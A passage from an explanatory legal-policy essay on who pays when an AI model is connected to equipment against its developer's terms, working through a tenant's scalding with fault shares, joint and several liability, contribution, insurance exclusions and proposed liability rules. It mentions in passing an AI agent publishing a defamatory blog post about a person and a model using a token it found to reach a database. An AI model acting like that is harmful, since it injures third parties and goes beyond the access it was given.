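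These rules resemble Ramakrishnan's proposal to let juries infer carelessness from a clear malfunction, but go further because the claimant does not have to show carelessness at all. They are less useful if the developer has deleted its logs, which may happen long before the claimant's three years to sue run out.

### What moves responsibility to the outsider

| Law | Intended use | Developer's knowledge | Control | Modification |
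|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developer answers only for uses it intended, advertised or otherwise provided for | A component's maker is not a developer without actual knowledge | No separate test | An outsider's change of use can take the earlier developer out of the act |
| California AB 316 | Moves nothing | Moves nothing, but leaves foreseeability open | Moves nothing | Anyone who modified the AI loses the autonomy defence |
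| AI Act, Article 25 | A new high-risk purpose makes the outsider the provider | No separate test | No separate test | A substantial change to a high-risk system has the same effect |
| Directive 2024/2853 | Helps a court decide whether the product was defective | No separate test | Determines which components and changes a manufacturer answers for | A substantial change outside the manufacturer's control makes the outsider a manufacturer |

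The laws differ most when a developer learns of a forbidden use and keeps supplying the model. In Colorado, the developer could lose the exclusion for component makers but would still not be liable for discrimination, because knowing about a use does not amount to intending it. In California, the developer would find it much harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Article 25 contains no rule about knowledge, so the outsider would remain the provider. Under the Directive, a claimant could argue that the developer had consented to the outsider's changes by continuing to supply the model. The developer would reply that it had prohibited them in writing, and the articles do not settle the dispute.

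In the scalding case, Colorado's act would not help anyone, because the tenant is not complaining of discrimination. In California, the contractor could not argue in its defense that the model had acted on its own, but every defendant could still dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that the others were at fault. If the building were in the EU, Article 25 would probably not apply, since the contractor used the model to automate hot water and not to prevent injuries. The Directive would help the tenant most, if the system entered service after 8 December 2026 and national law had implemented the new rules. The contractor would be liable as the manufacturer of a defective system, and the owner might be too, because the definition of a manufacturer includes someone who has a product designed. The controller's maker could be liable because its own product accepted any temperature. The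 developer would be liable only if the model was itself defective, and it could try to prove that the danger came from the contractor's design.

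## Dividing the loss, with a worked example

When several firms are liable for the same injury, a court also has to decide how much each must pay and who bears the loss if one of them can't pay. In the United States, a jury, or a judge if there is no jury, usually sets the total loss and then divides the fault in percentages.

Suppose the tenant proves her claims against all four firms and her loss is $1,000,000. The jury assigns 60% of the fault to the contractor, 20% to the building's owner, 10% to the developer and 10% to the controller's maker. The contractor is insolvent and has no insurance, so nobody can collect its $600,000 share. These percentages are illustrative, and another jury could choose very different ones.

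### How a jury sets the shares

Under the Michigan Legislature's *Revised Judicature Act of 1961* (1961), jurors weigh the nature of each person's conduct and how far it caused the damage. Both factors weigh against the contractor, because it ignored a ban it had accepted and its harness sent the command. The controller's maker did nothing so deliberate, but a temperature limit in its product would have prevented the burn. The developer was further removed from the burn, but its share would probably be larger if an employee had read an email about the boiler and kept the account open.

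Someone can be assigned a share of the fault without being a party to the lawsuit. Under the Judicial Council of California's *Civil Jury Instructions* (2021), a defendant may blame a person who has settled or whom the victim never sued, but must prove that this person was at fault and that the fault was a substantial factor in the harm. A company that hosted the model could also appear on the verdict form; Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* lists such companies among those who might share responsibility. Fault may be hard to prove if several companies' AI agents pass work to one another. Srinivasan argues that without a record of what the agents exchanged, a court has no evidence for dividing the fault.

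People disagree about percentages even when they have the same evidence. Votruba (2020), in *Dividing Responsibility*, asked 210 American adults about a driver who sped through fog and hit a bus that was partly blocking the road. Those who thought the driver negligent gave him 63% of the responsibility on average, but the standard deviation was 27 percentage points, and individual answers, which tended to be multiples of ten, ran from 0 to 100. The participants answered alone after reading a few sentences, so real juries, which hear evidence and deliberate, may vary less. But Votruba notes that courts are reluctant to change a jury's percentages, so the tenant may have to accept whatever number her jury picks.

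Past verdicts are only a rough guide to the developer's 10%. Juries assigned 5% to the maker of the meat grinder in *Liriano* and 30% to the maker of the digging machine in *Hoover*. Both companies had made the machine that injured someone, whereas the developer supplied a general-purpose model and had forbidden this use of it.

The tenant did nothing wrong, so her share of the fault is zero. Some victims will be partly at fault, such as a hobbyist who connects a model to a kiln and burns down his shed. If a jury found the hobbyist 60% at fault, California would let him recover the other 40% of his loss from whoever else was liable. Most states would give him nothing, because they bar a claimant whose fault passes a threshold of about half. When Votruba reviewed the law in 2019, four states and the District of Columbia still barred anyone who was even 1% at fault.

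### Who bears the contractor's share

Under *several liability*, each wrongdoer pays only its own share of the loss. The owner pays $200,000, and the developer and the controller's maker pay $100,000 each. The tenant recovers $400,000 and bears the contractor's unpaid $600,000 share herself. Michigan applies this rule to most injury claims.

*Joint and several liability* lets the victim collect the whole loss from any one wrongdoer. The tenant could demand $1,000,000 from the developer alone, even though it was only 10% at fault, and leave it to recover what it can from the others. The European Union's product liability directive applies the same rule to firms that are liable for the same damage.

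Courts and voters have disagreed about whether joint or several liability is fairer. Supporters of joint liability argue that each defendant's carelessness was a cause of the whole injury, and that an innocent victim should not go unpaid because one wrongdoer is bankrupt. Opponents argue that lawyers will pursue whichever defendant has the most money, even if it did little to cause the injury. An AI developer is an obvious target, so it has a strong interest in several liability.

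If the solvent defendants must cover a missing share, they need a rule for splitting it. The California Court of Appeal's *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983) concerned a $1.5 million verdict against a hospital (10% at fault) and two doctors, Lurie (40%) and Schlossman (50%). Schlossman filed for bankruptcy after the hospital had paid $500,000 and Lurie had paid $1 million. Lurie wanted to split Schlossman's $750,000 share equally with the hospital. The court instead divided it one to four, in proportion to the hospital's and Lurie's fault, so the hospital's final cost was $300,000 and Lurie owed it $200,000.

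In the boiler example, that method divides the missing $600,000 in the ratio 20:10:10. The owner pays an extra $300,000, for a total of $500,000. The developer and the controller's maker each pay an extra $150,000, for a total of $250,000 each. An equal split would raise the developer's total to $300,000 and lower the owner's to $400,000. Equal division has some history, since the "pro rata" shares in a 1955 model law were equal regardless of fault, according to Open Casebook's *Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act (1955)*.

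Another approach keeps joint liability but spreads any uncollectible share among everyone at fault, including the victim. Brewer, writing about Missouri law, describes a model statute that does this, the Uniform Comparative Fault Act. A blameless tenant would recover the same amount under the act as under ordinary joint and several liability. If she were 10% at fault and the contractor 50%, she would recover $800,000 under the act instead of $900,000.

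### California's split between money losses and suffering

In 1986 California's voters adopted Proposition 51, a compromise between the two rules. Its central provision, *Civil Code section 1431.2*, separates economic damages from non-economic damages. Economic damages are verifiable monetary losses, such as medical bills, lost earnings and repairs. Non-economic damages include pain, emotional distress and injury to reputation. Defendants remain jointly liable for economic damages, but each pays only its own share of non-economic damages.

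Suppose $600,000 of the tenant's loss is economic and $400,000 is non-economic, and she sues in negligence. She can recover the full $600,000 from any solvent defendant. Of the $400,000, she can recover only the 40% that the jury assigned to solvent defendants, which is $160,000. Her total is $760,000, and she bears the remaining $240,000.

| Rule, with the contractor insolvent | Tenant recovers | Owner pays | Developer pays | Controller's maker pays | Tenant bears |
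|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $400,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| Joint and several, missing share divided by fault | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several, missing share divided equally | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| Proposition 51 | $760,000 | $380,000 | $190,000 | $190,000 | $240,000 |

How much a victim recovers in California therefore depends heavily on the kind of injury. A victim who lost a career would recover more of the same $1,000,000 than one whose main loss was years of pain.

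The division of the loss also depends on the kind of claim. According to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1207B. Strict Liability* (2017), companies in one product's chain of distribution cannot reduce what they owe the victim by blaming each other, and each remains liable for both kinds of damages. If a court treated the finished hot-water system as one defective product and the contractor as one of its suppliers, the tenant might recover the full $1,000,000 from another company in that chain. If the court treated only the controller as the defective product, its maker could still ask the jury to compare its fault with the contractor's careless installation.

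All these figures assume that the owner is liable only for its own carelessness. Many states, however, also hold landlords responsible when a contractor fails to keep a building safe. In *Srithong v. Total Investment Co.* (1994), a California appeals court held that Proposition 51 does not reduce a landlord's liability for such a failure. Under that rule, the owner would be liable for the contractor's 60% as well as its own 20%, and the tenant could recover the full loss. The owner would pay $800,000, and the developer and the controller's maker would pay $100,000 each.

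### Thresholds in Oregon and Minnesota

Some states make a defendant cover an uncollectible share only if its own fault exceeds a certain level. Under the Oregon Revised Statutes' *Liability of defendants several only*, a court reallocates such a share among the other parties, but not to anyone whose fault is 25% or less. All three solvent defendants fall under that limit, so the tenant recovers $400,000.

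One percentage point can greatly change this result. If the jury put the owner at 25% and the contractor at 55%, the owner would pay $250,000 and the tenant would recover $450,000. At 26% and 54%, the owner would be the only solvent defendant above the threshold. Under the statute's wording, it would then pay $800,000, made up of its own $260,000 and the contractor's $540,000, and the tenant would recover everything. That is a lot of money to depend on one point, given how widely Votruba's participants disagreed.

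Minnesota sets a higher threshold. Minnesota Statutes' *Apportionment of Damages* (2014) makes a defendant jointly liable if its fault exceeds 50%, and here only the contractor, who cannot pay, meets that test. In *Staab v. Diocese of St. Cloud* (2014), the state's Supreme Court held that the statute's general rule on reallocation does not make a severally liable defendant pay more than its own share. The tenant would again recover $400,000 in negligence.

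Under a separate Minnesota provision for product claims, a share that cannot be collected from one party in the chain of manufacture and distribution passes to the others in that chain. If the contractor counted as part of the chain, the developer and the controller's maker could have to cover its $600,000, but the owner would not.

### If the developer pays nothing

A legislature could bar claims against developers for uses they never intended. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation*, the state has done so for discrimination claims. Suppose a similar rule covered personal injury and removed the developer from the scalding case.

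The jury's percentages must still total 100, so the developer's 10 points have to count toward someone's share. The jury might add them to the contractor's share, since the contractor chose the forbidden use, or the court might leave them with the developer even though it owes nothing. The tenant recovers the same amount either way, because she cannot collect that 10 percent of her loss from an insolvent contractor or a protected developer.

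| Rule | Tenant recovers | Owner pays | Controller's maker pays | Who bears what the developer would have paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $300,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | Tenant, $100,000 |
| Joint and several, missing share divided by fault | $1,000,000 | $666,667 | $333,333 | Owner, $166,667; controller's maker, $83,333 |
| Proposition 51 | $720,000 | $480,000 | $240,000 | Owner, $100,000; controller's maker, $50,000; tenant, $40,000 |

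If the jury instead divided the developer's points among the other three in proportion, the tenant would recover slightly more, about $333,000 under several liability and $733,000 under Proposition 51.

In *DaFonte v. Up-Right, Inc.* (1992), the California Supreme Court considered a case in which the victim could not sue one of the parties at fault. A grape harvester drew in the arm of Mark DaFonte, a 15-year-old farm worker, on his second day at work. The jury assigned 45% of the fault to his employer, 40% to the harvester's maker and 15% to him. Workers' compensation law barred him from suing the employer. The court held that the maker did not have to pay the employer's 45% share of the $300,000 in non-economic damages, so DaFonte could not recover that $135,000.

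A bar on developer liability would probably work the same way in California unless the legislature provided otherwise. The owner and the controller's maker would bear part of the cost, though they did not choose the forbidden use either. Under several liability, the tenant would bear most or all of it, depending on how the jury reassigned the developer's share of the fault.

### Contribution, indemnities and caps

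*Contribution* is a claim that a defendant who has paid more than its share brings against the others who were liable. Californian lawyers often call it partial indemnity, because in *American Motorcycle Association v. Superior Court* (1978) the California Supreme Court adapted an older indemnity rule to divide costs by fault.

Suppose joint and several liability applies and the tenant collects $1,000,000 from the developer. The developer can then claim $500,000 from the owner and $250,000 from the controller's maker, so that it bears only its own $250,000 share. Until they pay, the developer bears the full amount, and it may have to sue them. If the controller's maker also became insolvent, the owner would end up paying about $667,000 and the developer about $333,000.

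The solvent defendants keep their claims against the contractor. If its bankruptcy paid creditors ten cents on the dollar, these defendants would recover $60,000 of the missing $600,000. The order in *Paradise Valley* required the hospital and Lurie to share any such recovery in the same ratio as the loss. Here the owner would receive $30,000, and the developer and the controller's maker would receive $15,000 each.

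An indemnity moves the cost only after the victim's claim is settled. If the contractor were solvent, it would bear $600,000 and the developer $100,000. A valid indemnity would shift the developer's $100,000 to the contractor, raising the contractor's total to $700,000. The tenant would still receive $1,000,000.

The same indemnity is worth little if the contractor is insolvent. Joint and several liability raises the developer's cost to $250,000, and a bankruptcy that pays ten cents on the dollar would return only $25,000 of that. The indemnity is therefore least useful when the developer owes the most. A developer that relies on indemnities has reason to ask customers for proof of insurance, since a small contractor is unlikely to have $1,000,000 of its own.

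A liability cap helps the developer when the contractor claims against it. Suppose the contractor is solvent, pays the tenant the whole $1,000,000 and seeks the developer's $100,000 share. If the contractor had paid $2,400 in fees over the previous year, and its contract with the developer capped all claims at twelve months' fees, it would recover $2,400 and bear the other $97,600 itself. The contractor might argue that the cap covers only claims for breach of contract, so the outcome depends on the cap's wording.

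The owner and the controller's maker never agreed to the cap, so it does not limit their contribution claims. If the contractor had also given the developer a valid indemnity, it would gain nothing by claiming contribution from the developer, because it would have to reimburse any share the developer paid.

### What insurers cover in 2026

The contractor's insolvency would matter much less if the contractor had insurance. A policy that paid the contractor's $600,000 would let the tenant recover her whole loss under every rule described here. Contractors usually buy *commercial general liability* insurance for claims over injuries and property damage. For years these policies did not mention AI, so they had no exclusion for it and could cover an AI accident.

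In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose forms many American insurers use, made three new standard exclusions available. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them.

| ISO form | What it excludes if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
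| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under separate cover for products and completed work |

Personal and advertising injury generally includes defamation, so the first two forms could affect a claim like Scott Shambaugh's over the AI agent's blog post.

The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 35 08, defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create "content or responses". A language model that returns a boiler temperature easily fits that definition, even though people don't usually call a temperature setting content.

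The phrase "arising out of" is also broad. The insurance broker Gallagher warns clients in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor. The owner's insurer could then refuse to pay for the owner's failure to ask about safeguards, because a model had set the temperature. The controller maker's insurer could refuse on the same grounds, although the controller contained no AI. If the owner could not pay without insurance, the tenant would recover only $200,000 under several liability, while under joint and several liability the developer and the controller's maker would each have to pay $500,000.

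Policyholders can contest such refusals. Courts generally read exclusions narrowly and require the insurer to prove that one applies. Alana McMullin, a defense lawyer in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that no leading case had yet shown how courts would interpret the AI exclusions. She expected insurers to adopt some version quickly in most lines of insurance, but Joe Lam of ISO's parent company, Verisk, did not know how many were using the forms. Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion* tells construction firms that the forms are optional. An investigator therefore needs the policy with all its endorsements, because the policy year doesn't show whether it contains an exclusion.

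Other kinds of insurance may cover losses that involve no physical injury. According to the law firm Fenwick, cyber policies could cover data breaches involving AI, and technology errors-and-omissions policies could cover liability for faulty software. A claim over a deleted database would fit more naturally under an errors-and-omissions policy.

Exclusions are spreading there too. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for errors-and-omissions and directors-and-officers policies. Its definition of AI, as quoted by Jones Day (2026), covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations or decisions. That goes well beyond generative AI and could include an ordinary program that predicts when a boiler will fail.

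Some insurers cover the risk instead of excluding it. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and in 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling AI liability policies backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London. Fenwick says such explicit cover is less common than exclusions. If a contractor buys it for a forbidden connection and answers falsely when the insurer asks whether the project complies with the developer's terms, the insurer might be able to cancel the policy or refuse the claim.

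### Errors that change the figures

A few mistakes in dividing a loss can cost the victim more than any argument about a few percentage points.

- Treating the breach of the developer's terms as the whole cause. This would put 100% of the fault on the contractor, and the tenant would recover nothing from the other three. The breach helps to show that the contractor was careless, but it does not explain why the controller accepted 75 degrees or why the owner never asked about a limit.
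- Treating an indemnity as a defence against the victim. If a court dismissed the developer because the contractor had promised to cover its costs, the tenant would lose $100,000 under several liability. The developer has to pay her first and then pursue the contractor.
- Naming the AI as a party at fault. A jury that gave the model 30% and reduced everyone else's share in proportion would cut the tenant's recovery under several liability from $400,000 to $280,000. In California's jury instructions, a "person" who can receive a share may be an individual or a business entity. A mistake by the model belongs in the shares of the firms that built, connected or supervised it.
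- Reducing the damages twice. Jurors might award only $400,000 because the solvent defendants were 40% at fault. If the court then applied the percentages again, the tenant would receive $160,000. California's instructions therefore require jurors to set the total loss without considering anyone's share of the fault.

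## Choosing a rule for who should be responsible

Depending on how a state divides losses, the developer in the scalding case could bear nothing or as much as $300,000 for the same conduct. Legislators in 2026 were still arguing about which rule is right. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the surest way to keep AI safe is to make its creators liable for their products (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). He thinks existing law can achieve this better than new rules. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an AI agent might commit what would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds gaps in liability, especially for model developers. The gap is usually smaller after an unsanctioned connection,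 because somebody chose to make the connection, but that person may have no money or be impossible to find.

Europeans are having a similar argument. The European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for liability rules from members of the European Parliament. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, maintains that the AI Act is enough to address the risks of autonomous agents. But the Act gives injured people no right to compensation, so it does not determine who should pay them.

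### Six rules and three cases

Three cases help test a rule. In the first, the contractor from the scalding case has enough insurance to pay the tenant in full. In the second, a hobbyist opens an account under a false name, connects a hosted model to a motorised gate against the developer's terms, and disappears after the gate crushes a passer-by's hand. In the third, a small workshop downloads a model's weights, ignores a licence that forbids use with dangerous equipment, and lets the model run a furnace that burns a visitor. The workshop is easy to find but has little money.

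| Rule | Insured contractor | Anonymous hobbyist | Workshop with downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever makes the connection pays | Contractor | Nobody the victim can find | Workshop, as far as it can |
| Whoever runs the system pays, even if careful | Building's owner, or the developer if hosting counts as running | Nobody the victim can find, or the developer if hosting counts | Workshop, as far as it can |
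| The developer pays for harm from any use, even if careful | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply pays | Contractor or controller's maker | Usually the hobbyist | Usually the workshop |
| The developer pays from the moment it knows, or should know, of the danger | Developer, if it ignored a warning | Developer, if it ignored a warning | Developer, but only rarely |
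| Whoever can best pay or insure pays | Contractor's insurer | Developer | Developer |

### If the integrator pays

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in 2024 that only specific implementations of a technology should create liability, not the base models. For an unsanctioned connection, that would usually mean the integrator pays for any harm. The integrator chooses the task, knows the equipment and can add a safety limit, and it has a reason to add one if it must pay for burns. Customers who only want help with spreadsheets also do not have to pay higher prices to cover accidents with other people's boilers.

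Ramakrishnan, who cites Ng's post, calls it indefensible to say that developers should never be liable for misuse. The hobbyist's case supports him. Even if the developer had ignored three complaints about the gate, the passer-by would have nobody to sue under a rule that based responsibility only on who made the connection.

A legislature would also have to define "makes the connection". In the PocketOS case, the model reached the database using a token it found, without anyone writing code to link the two. The rule would work better if it covered whoever gave the model the access it used.

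A weaker version of the rule protects developers only from liability for uses they did not intend, as Colorado does for discrimination claims. The main objection is that a developer could define its responsibility through its own paperwork, which is also the sceptic's complaint about broad bans. Colorado addresses this by looking at the developer's documentation and marketing as well as its terms.

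However, if describing a use in a guide counts as intending it, a developer's lawyers may delete the page that explains how to limit a boiler's temperature. A statute could prevent this by stating that safety instructions do not count as promotion.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, would rely even more on paperwork. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he imagines AI systems negotiating a contract for each commercial use, with terms that depend on the risk. The developer would offer a florist generous protection and a hospital less. Developers that took part would receive a shield against tort claims. One of his readers objected that the hard question concerns injured people who have no contract with the developer. Ball says the contracts could include compensation for outsiders, but the tenant would not take part in the negotiation. Legislators would have to set that compensation,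 because otherwise two companies could agree to pay her very little.

### If whoever runs the system pays

In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) argues that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them that way. If a company is liable for its human writers, lawyers and doctors but not for the AI that replaces them, it has an extra reason to replace them. An employer likewise has an extra reason to replace a boiler attendant if it must pay for the attendant's carelessness but not for the AI's. Schneier's rule would remove that incentive.

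It would also fix a problem that Kolt identifies in applying agency law to AI. A principal's liability often depends on how much control it has over the agent, so a company could reduce its liability by supervising its AI less. A company that is liable regardless of its control would not have this incentive.

A proposal on an online forum, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, would treat whatever a model does as the act of whoever deploys it. Unlike Schneier, it uses "deploy" in its examples to mean running the model rather than using the finished system. Google is responsible for another company's model if it runs that model on its own hardware, and a private person is responsible for a downloaded model that they run. By that definition, the developer that hosts the boiler's model would pay for the tenant's burns, while the building's owner might pay nothing.

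The definition could also change how developers supply their models. If hosting a model makes them liable and releasing its weights does not, they have a reason to release the weights, and released weights make dangerous uses harder to stop. A statute should therefore place this liability on whoever uses the finished system in their own activities.

The forum proposal includes criminal liability, which several commenters opposed. One compared the owner of an AI system to the owner of a dog that bites someone, and argued that the owner should pay the medical bills but not be treated as if they had bitten the victim themselves. That seems right for unsanctioned connections, where the victim mainly needs money and prosecutors can already charge people who are reckless. Another commenter pointed out that individuals could set up a limited liability company just to run the AI. The company would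 owe the damages but have almost no money to pay them, so no-fault liability must come with compulsory insurance.

### If the developer pays for every use

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue them. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an AI governance nonprofit, is much narrower. It applies only to catastrophic harm and only to the few companies that train or control the most advanced models, so it would not help the tenant.

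Strict developer liability is attractive because a victim can claim from a company that is usually easy to find and able to pay. It could also affect whether a developer releases a model at all. Weil argues that courts applying negligence law consider only whether a company took enough precautions, so negligence law cannot deal with dangers that no known precaution prevents. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find the release itself careless. He quotes a British judge's remark, in a 1951 case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, that if cricket cannot be played on a ground without substantial risk, it should not be played there at all. Courts can do this, but a jury may find it harder to decide that releasing a product was careless than to fault a company for leaving out a safeguard.

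Strict liability works badly when the possible harm exceeds everything the developer owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion in damage. It can choose among these safety programmes:

| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk of disaster | Society's expected loss | Developer's expected loss under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
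| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Upgrading from the basic programme to the advanced one costs $40 million and saves society $1 billion, but it saves the developer only $25 million, because it cannot lose more than it has. Strict liability therefore gives the developer no financial reason to upgrade. Under negligence, the advanced programme might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful, which would remove the whole $50 million in liability and make the upgrade worthwhile.

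On Ramakrishnan's own figures, negligence would not also encourage the comprehensive programme, though he thinks it would. That programme costs $190 million more than the basic one and can save the developer at most $50 million, so a regulator would have to require it. These figures matter for the Future of Life Institute's bill, which deals with disasters of this size, but much less for a scald from a boiler, because any large developer can afford the damages.

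Strict liability would be hardest on companies that release weights. They cannot see how people use a downloaded model, and may earn no money from it to pay claims. Some would stop releasing weights, and the public would lose benefits such as independent safety research, greater privacy and less concentration of power in a few companies. But Ramakrishnan also describes an incentive to release weights. A hosted model leaves logs, whereas victims of a cyberattack may be unable to prove which downloaded model the attacker used. A developer worried about claims might therefore prefer to release weights, even though doing so is riskier. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive because a jury can count that decision against the developer. In the workshop's case, the computer that ran the furnace would probably show which model was used, so the developer would have to pay.

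### If the cheapest preventer pays

Herbosch wants liability to fall on the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost, and usually expects that to be the developer. The forum proposal includes a similar claim, that regulation works best when the party most able to prevent harm takes full responsibility, regardless of fault. Neither source establishes who that party is after an unsanctioned connection. The answer depends on how much prevention would cost each party, so an example with assumed figures may help.

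Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 business customers, 1,000 of whom have each connected its model to a hot-water system. Over its life, each system has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a scalding that does $1,000,000 in harm. The expected loss is $1,000 per system, or $1,000,000 in total. A separate temperature limiter costs $300 per system to install and prevents 90% of these accidents. The developer could instead pay staff to review every customer's project at $50 each, but this would prevent only half of the accidents because some customers would describe their projects vaguely or lie.

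| Precaution | Cost | Expected loss prevented | Cost per dollar of loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiters at 1,000 sites | $300,000 | $900,000 | 33 cents |
| Review of 1,000,000 customers | $50,000,000 | $500,000 | $100 |

The integrators can prevent the harm far more cheaply. Making the developer strictly liable would not lead it to review its customers, since the reviews would cost $50,000,000 and the claims only $1,000,000. It would probably raise its prices by about a dollar per customer instead. The number of scaldings would stay the same unless the developer also found a way to make integrators fit limiters.

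A cheap central safeguard could reverse the answer. Suppose that for $200,000 the developer could add an automatic check that blocks scalding settings whenever a tool's description mentions tap water. The check would miss tools with names like "update_value", so assume it also prevents half of the accidents. With 1,000 sites, it costs 40 cents per dollar of loss prevented, slightly more than the limiters. It becomes cheaper than the limiters above 1,200 sites, and with 50,000 sites it costs less than one cent per dollar of loss prevented.

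Even then, the integrators should install limiters. With a limiter at each of 50,000 sites, the remaining expected loss is $5,000,000. The check would prevent half of that if the two safeguards fail independently, so it is worth adding. With only 1,000 sites, it would save just $50,000 and would not be worth its cost. If only the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply has to pay for it, the others have no reason to take precautions that are also worthwhile.

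Other facts can change the answer too:

- The developer already knows about a particular boiler. It no longer has to search a million customers, and a warning email costs almost nothing.
- The controller's maker can build in a limit for $5. Fitting it to 50,000 controllers costs $250,000, less than installing 1,000 limiters later, and also protects tenants from faulty timers and typing errors.
- The limiter is expensive. If an old controller needs replacing for $5,000, the precaution costs more than the $900 of expected loss it prevents. The better choice may be not to connect the model at all.
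- No limit on the actuator would work. A thermostat can block 75 degrees, but no simple setting blocks a defamatory blog post like the one about Scott Shambaugh. Training the model not to write such attacks would protect everyone, so the developer's share of responsibility could be larger.

Parties rarely know before an accident what it would cost each of them to prevent it, and experts will dispute those costs afterwards. It is therefore better to consider who can prevent accidents most cheaply when choosing a general rule than to ask a jury to decide that in every case.

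### If the developer pays once it knows

A knowledge rule fits the economics better than a general duty to search, because a specific warning makes prevention cheap. Several proposals in the US Congress come close to a knowledge rule. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft, would give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. It also covers the operators of AI agents and includes criminal liability, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Both proposals go further than a knowledge rule, because a developer can foresee hacking without having heard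 of a particular hacker.

If a rule required actual knowledge, a developer could avoid responsibility by not looking, as in tort law. The usual fix is *constructive knowledge*, which treats a company as knowing what a reasonable company in its position would have found out. A neighbour's complaint about the gate, for example, would count as a warning. This standard creates uncertainty, because almost any odd tool description can look like a warning after an accident. It might also lead a nervous developer to read far more of its customers' confidential data than safety requires. A short statutory list of warning signs would reduce both problems.

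Some commenters on the forum proposal prefer no-fault liability because a developer that must pay whether or not it was careless has less to fear from its own test results. Ramakrishnan considers this a partial solution at best. Evidence that a company knew of a danger can still lead to *punitive damages*, extra money meant to punish the defendant, and can help a victim prove that the model caused the harm.

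A *safe harbour* protects a company from some claims if it meets a set standard. Ball suggests one for developers that follow best practices written by industry or a standards body. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, describes a similar scheme that gives companies immunity in return for measures such as outside audits and disclosure. For unsanctioned connections, the standard could require a developer to scan for dangerous tools, provide an address for reports and answer those reports within days.

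A safe harbour also has drawbacks. Somebody has to write the standard and keep it current, and developers may do no more than it requires. Ball warns that courts tend to erode such protections over time. If the monitoring missed a case, the victim would have one fewer party to sue. The protection should therefore cover only what the developer failed to notice. A developer that read the complaint about the gate and did nothing should not be able to use a good audit as a defence.

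### If whoever has money pays

Kolt proposes judging each party by its ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it. Different companies can meet these two criteria. For example, the workshop could have fitted a safety cut-off, but only the developer can afford to compensate the visitor.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Congress, gives some weight to who can pay. Deployers could be liable for misusing a system or modifying it without authorization, but could ask a court to dismiss them from the case if the developer is available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). If a contractor who ignored a ban could also ask to be dismissed, the contractor would have much less reason to spend $300 on a limiter.

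Compulsory insurance keeps the cost with the person who created the risk. Most drivers must insure their cars, and a commenter on the forum proposal suggested the same for AI companies. For unsanctioned connections, requiring insurance from businesses that let models control dangerous equipment would be more useful than requiring it from AI companies. An insurer could demand a limiter before issuing a policy, and so do some of the checking the developer cannot afford. But small firms would pay more, the requirement would be hard to enforce against hobbyists, and it would fail if insurers kept excluding AI from their policies.

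A compensation fund could cover people whom insurance does not reach. Haykel calls no-fault schemes the "net", because they pay victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. A levy on developers' revenue could finance the fund. In the hot-water example, a dollar per customer would cover every expected scalding. But the levy would make careful customers pay for careless ones, and it would raise nothing from weights that a company gives away. Administrators would also have to decide which injuries an AI model had caused. Ramakrishnan doubts that such a scheme should be limited to AI, and it would be hard to justify compensating the tenant but not someone scalded because of a faulty timer.

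### Logs and identity

Whichever rule legislators choose, a victim needs to know whom to sue. Whenever one AI agent hands a task to another, Srinivasan would require a log showing which agent acted, which company developed it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would also need an identity that others can verify. Kolt discusses similar proposals for agent identifiers and real-time tracking of agents' activities.

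Identity checks would help most in the hobbyist's case. If the developer had verified the customer's name before allowing the model to use tools, the passer-by would know whom to sue. But the checks would also reduce privacy for millions of harmless users and create a database of identities that criminals could steal. A developer could limit both problems by requiring verification only for tools that appear to control dangerous equipment. Logs and identity checks are unreliable for downloaded models, because the person running the software can turn them off.

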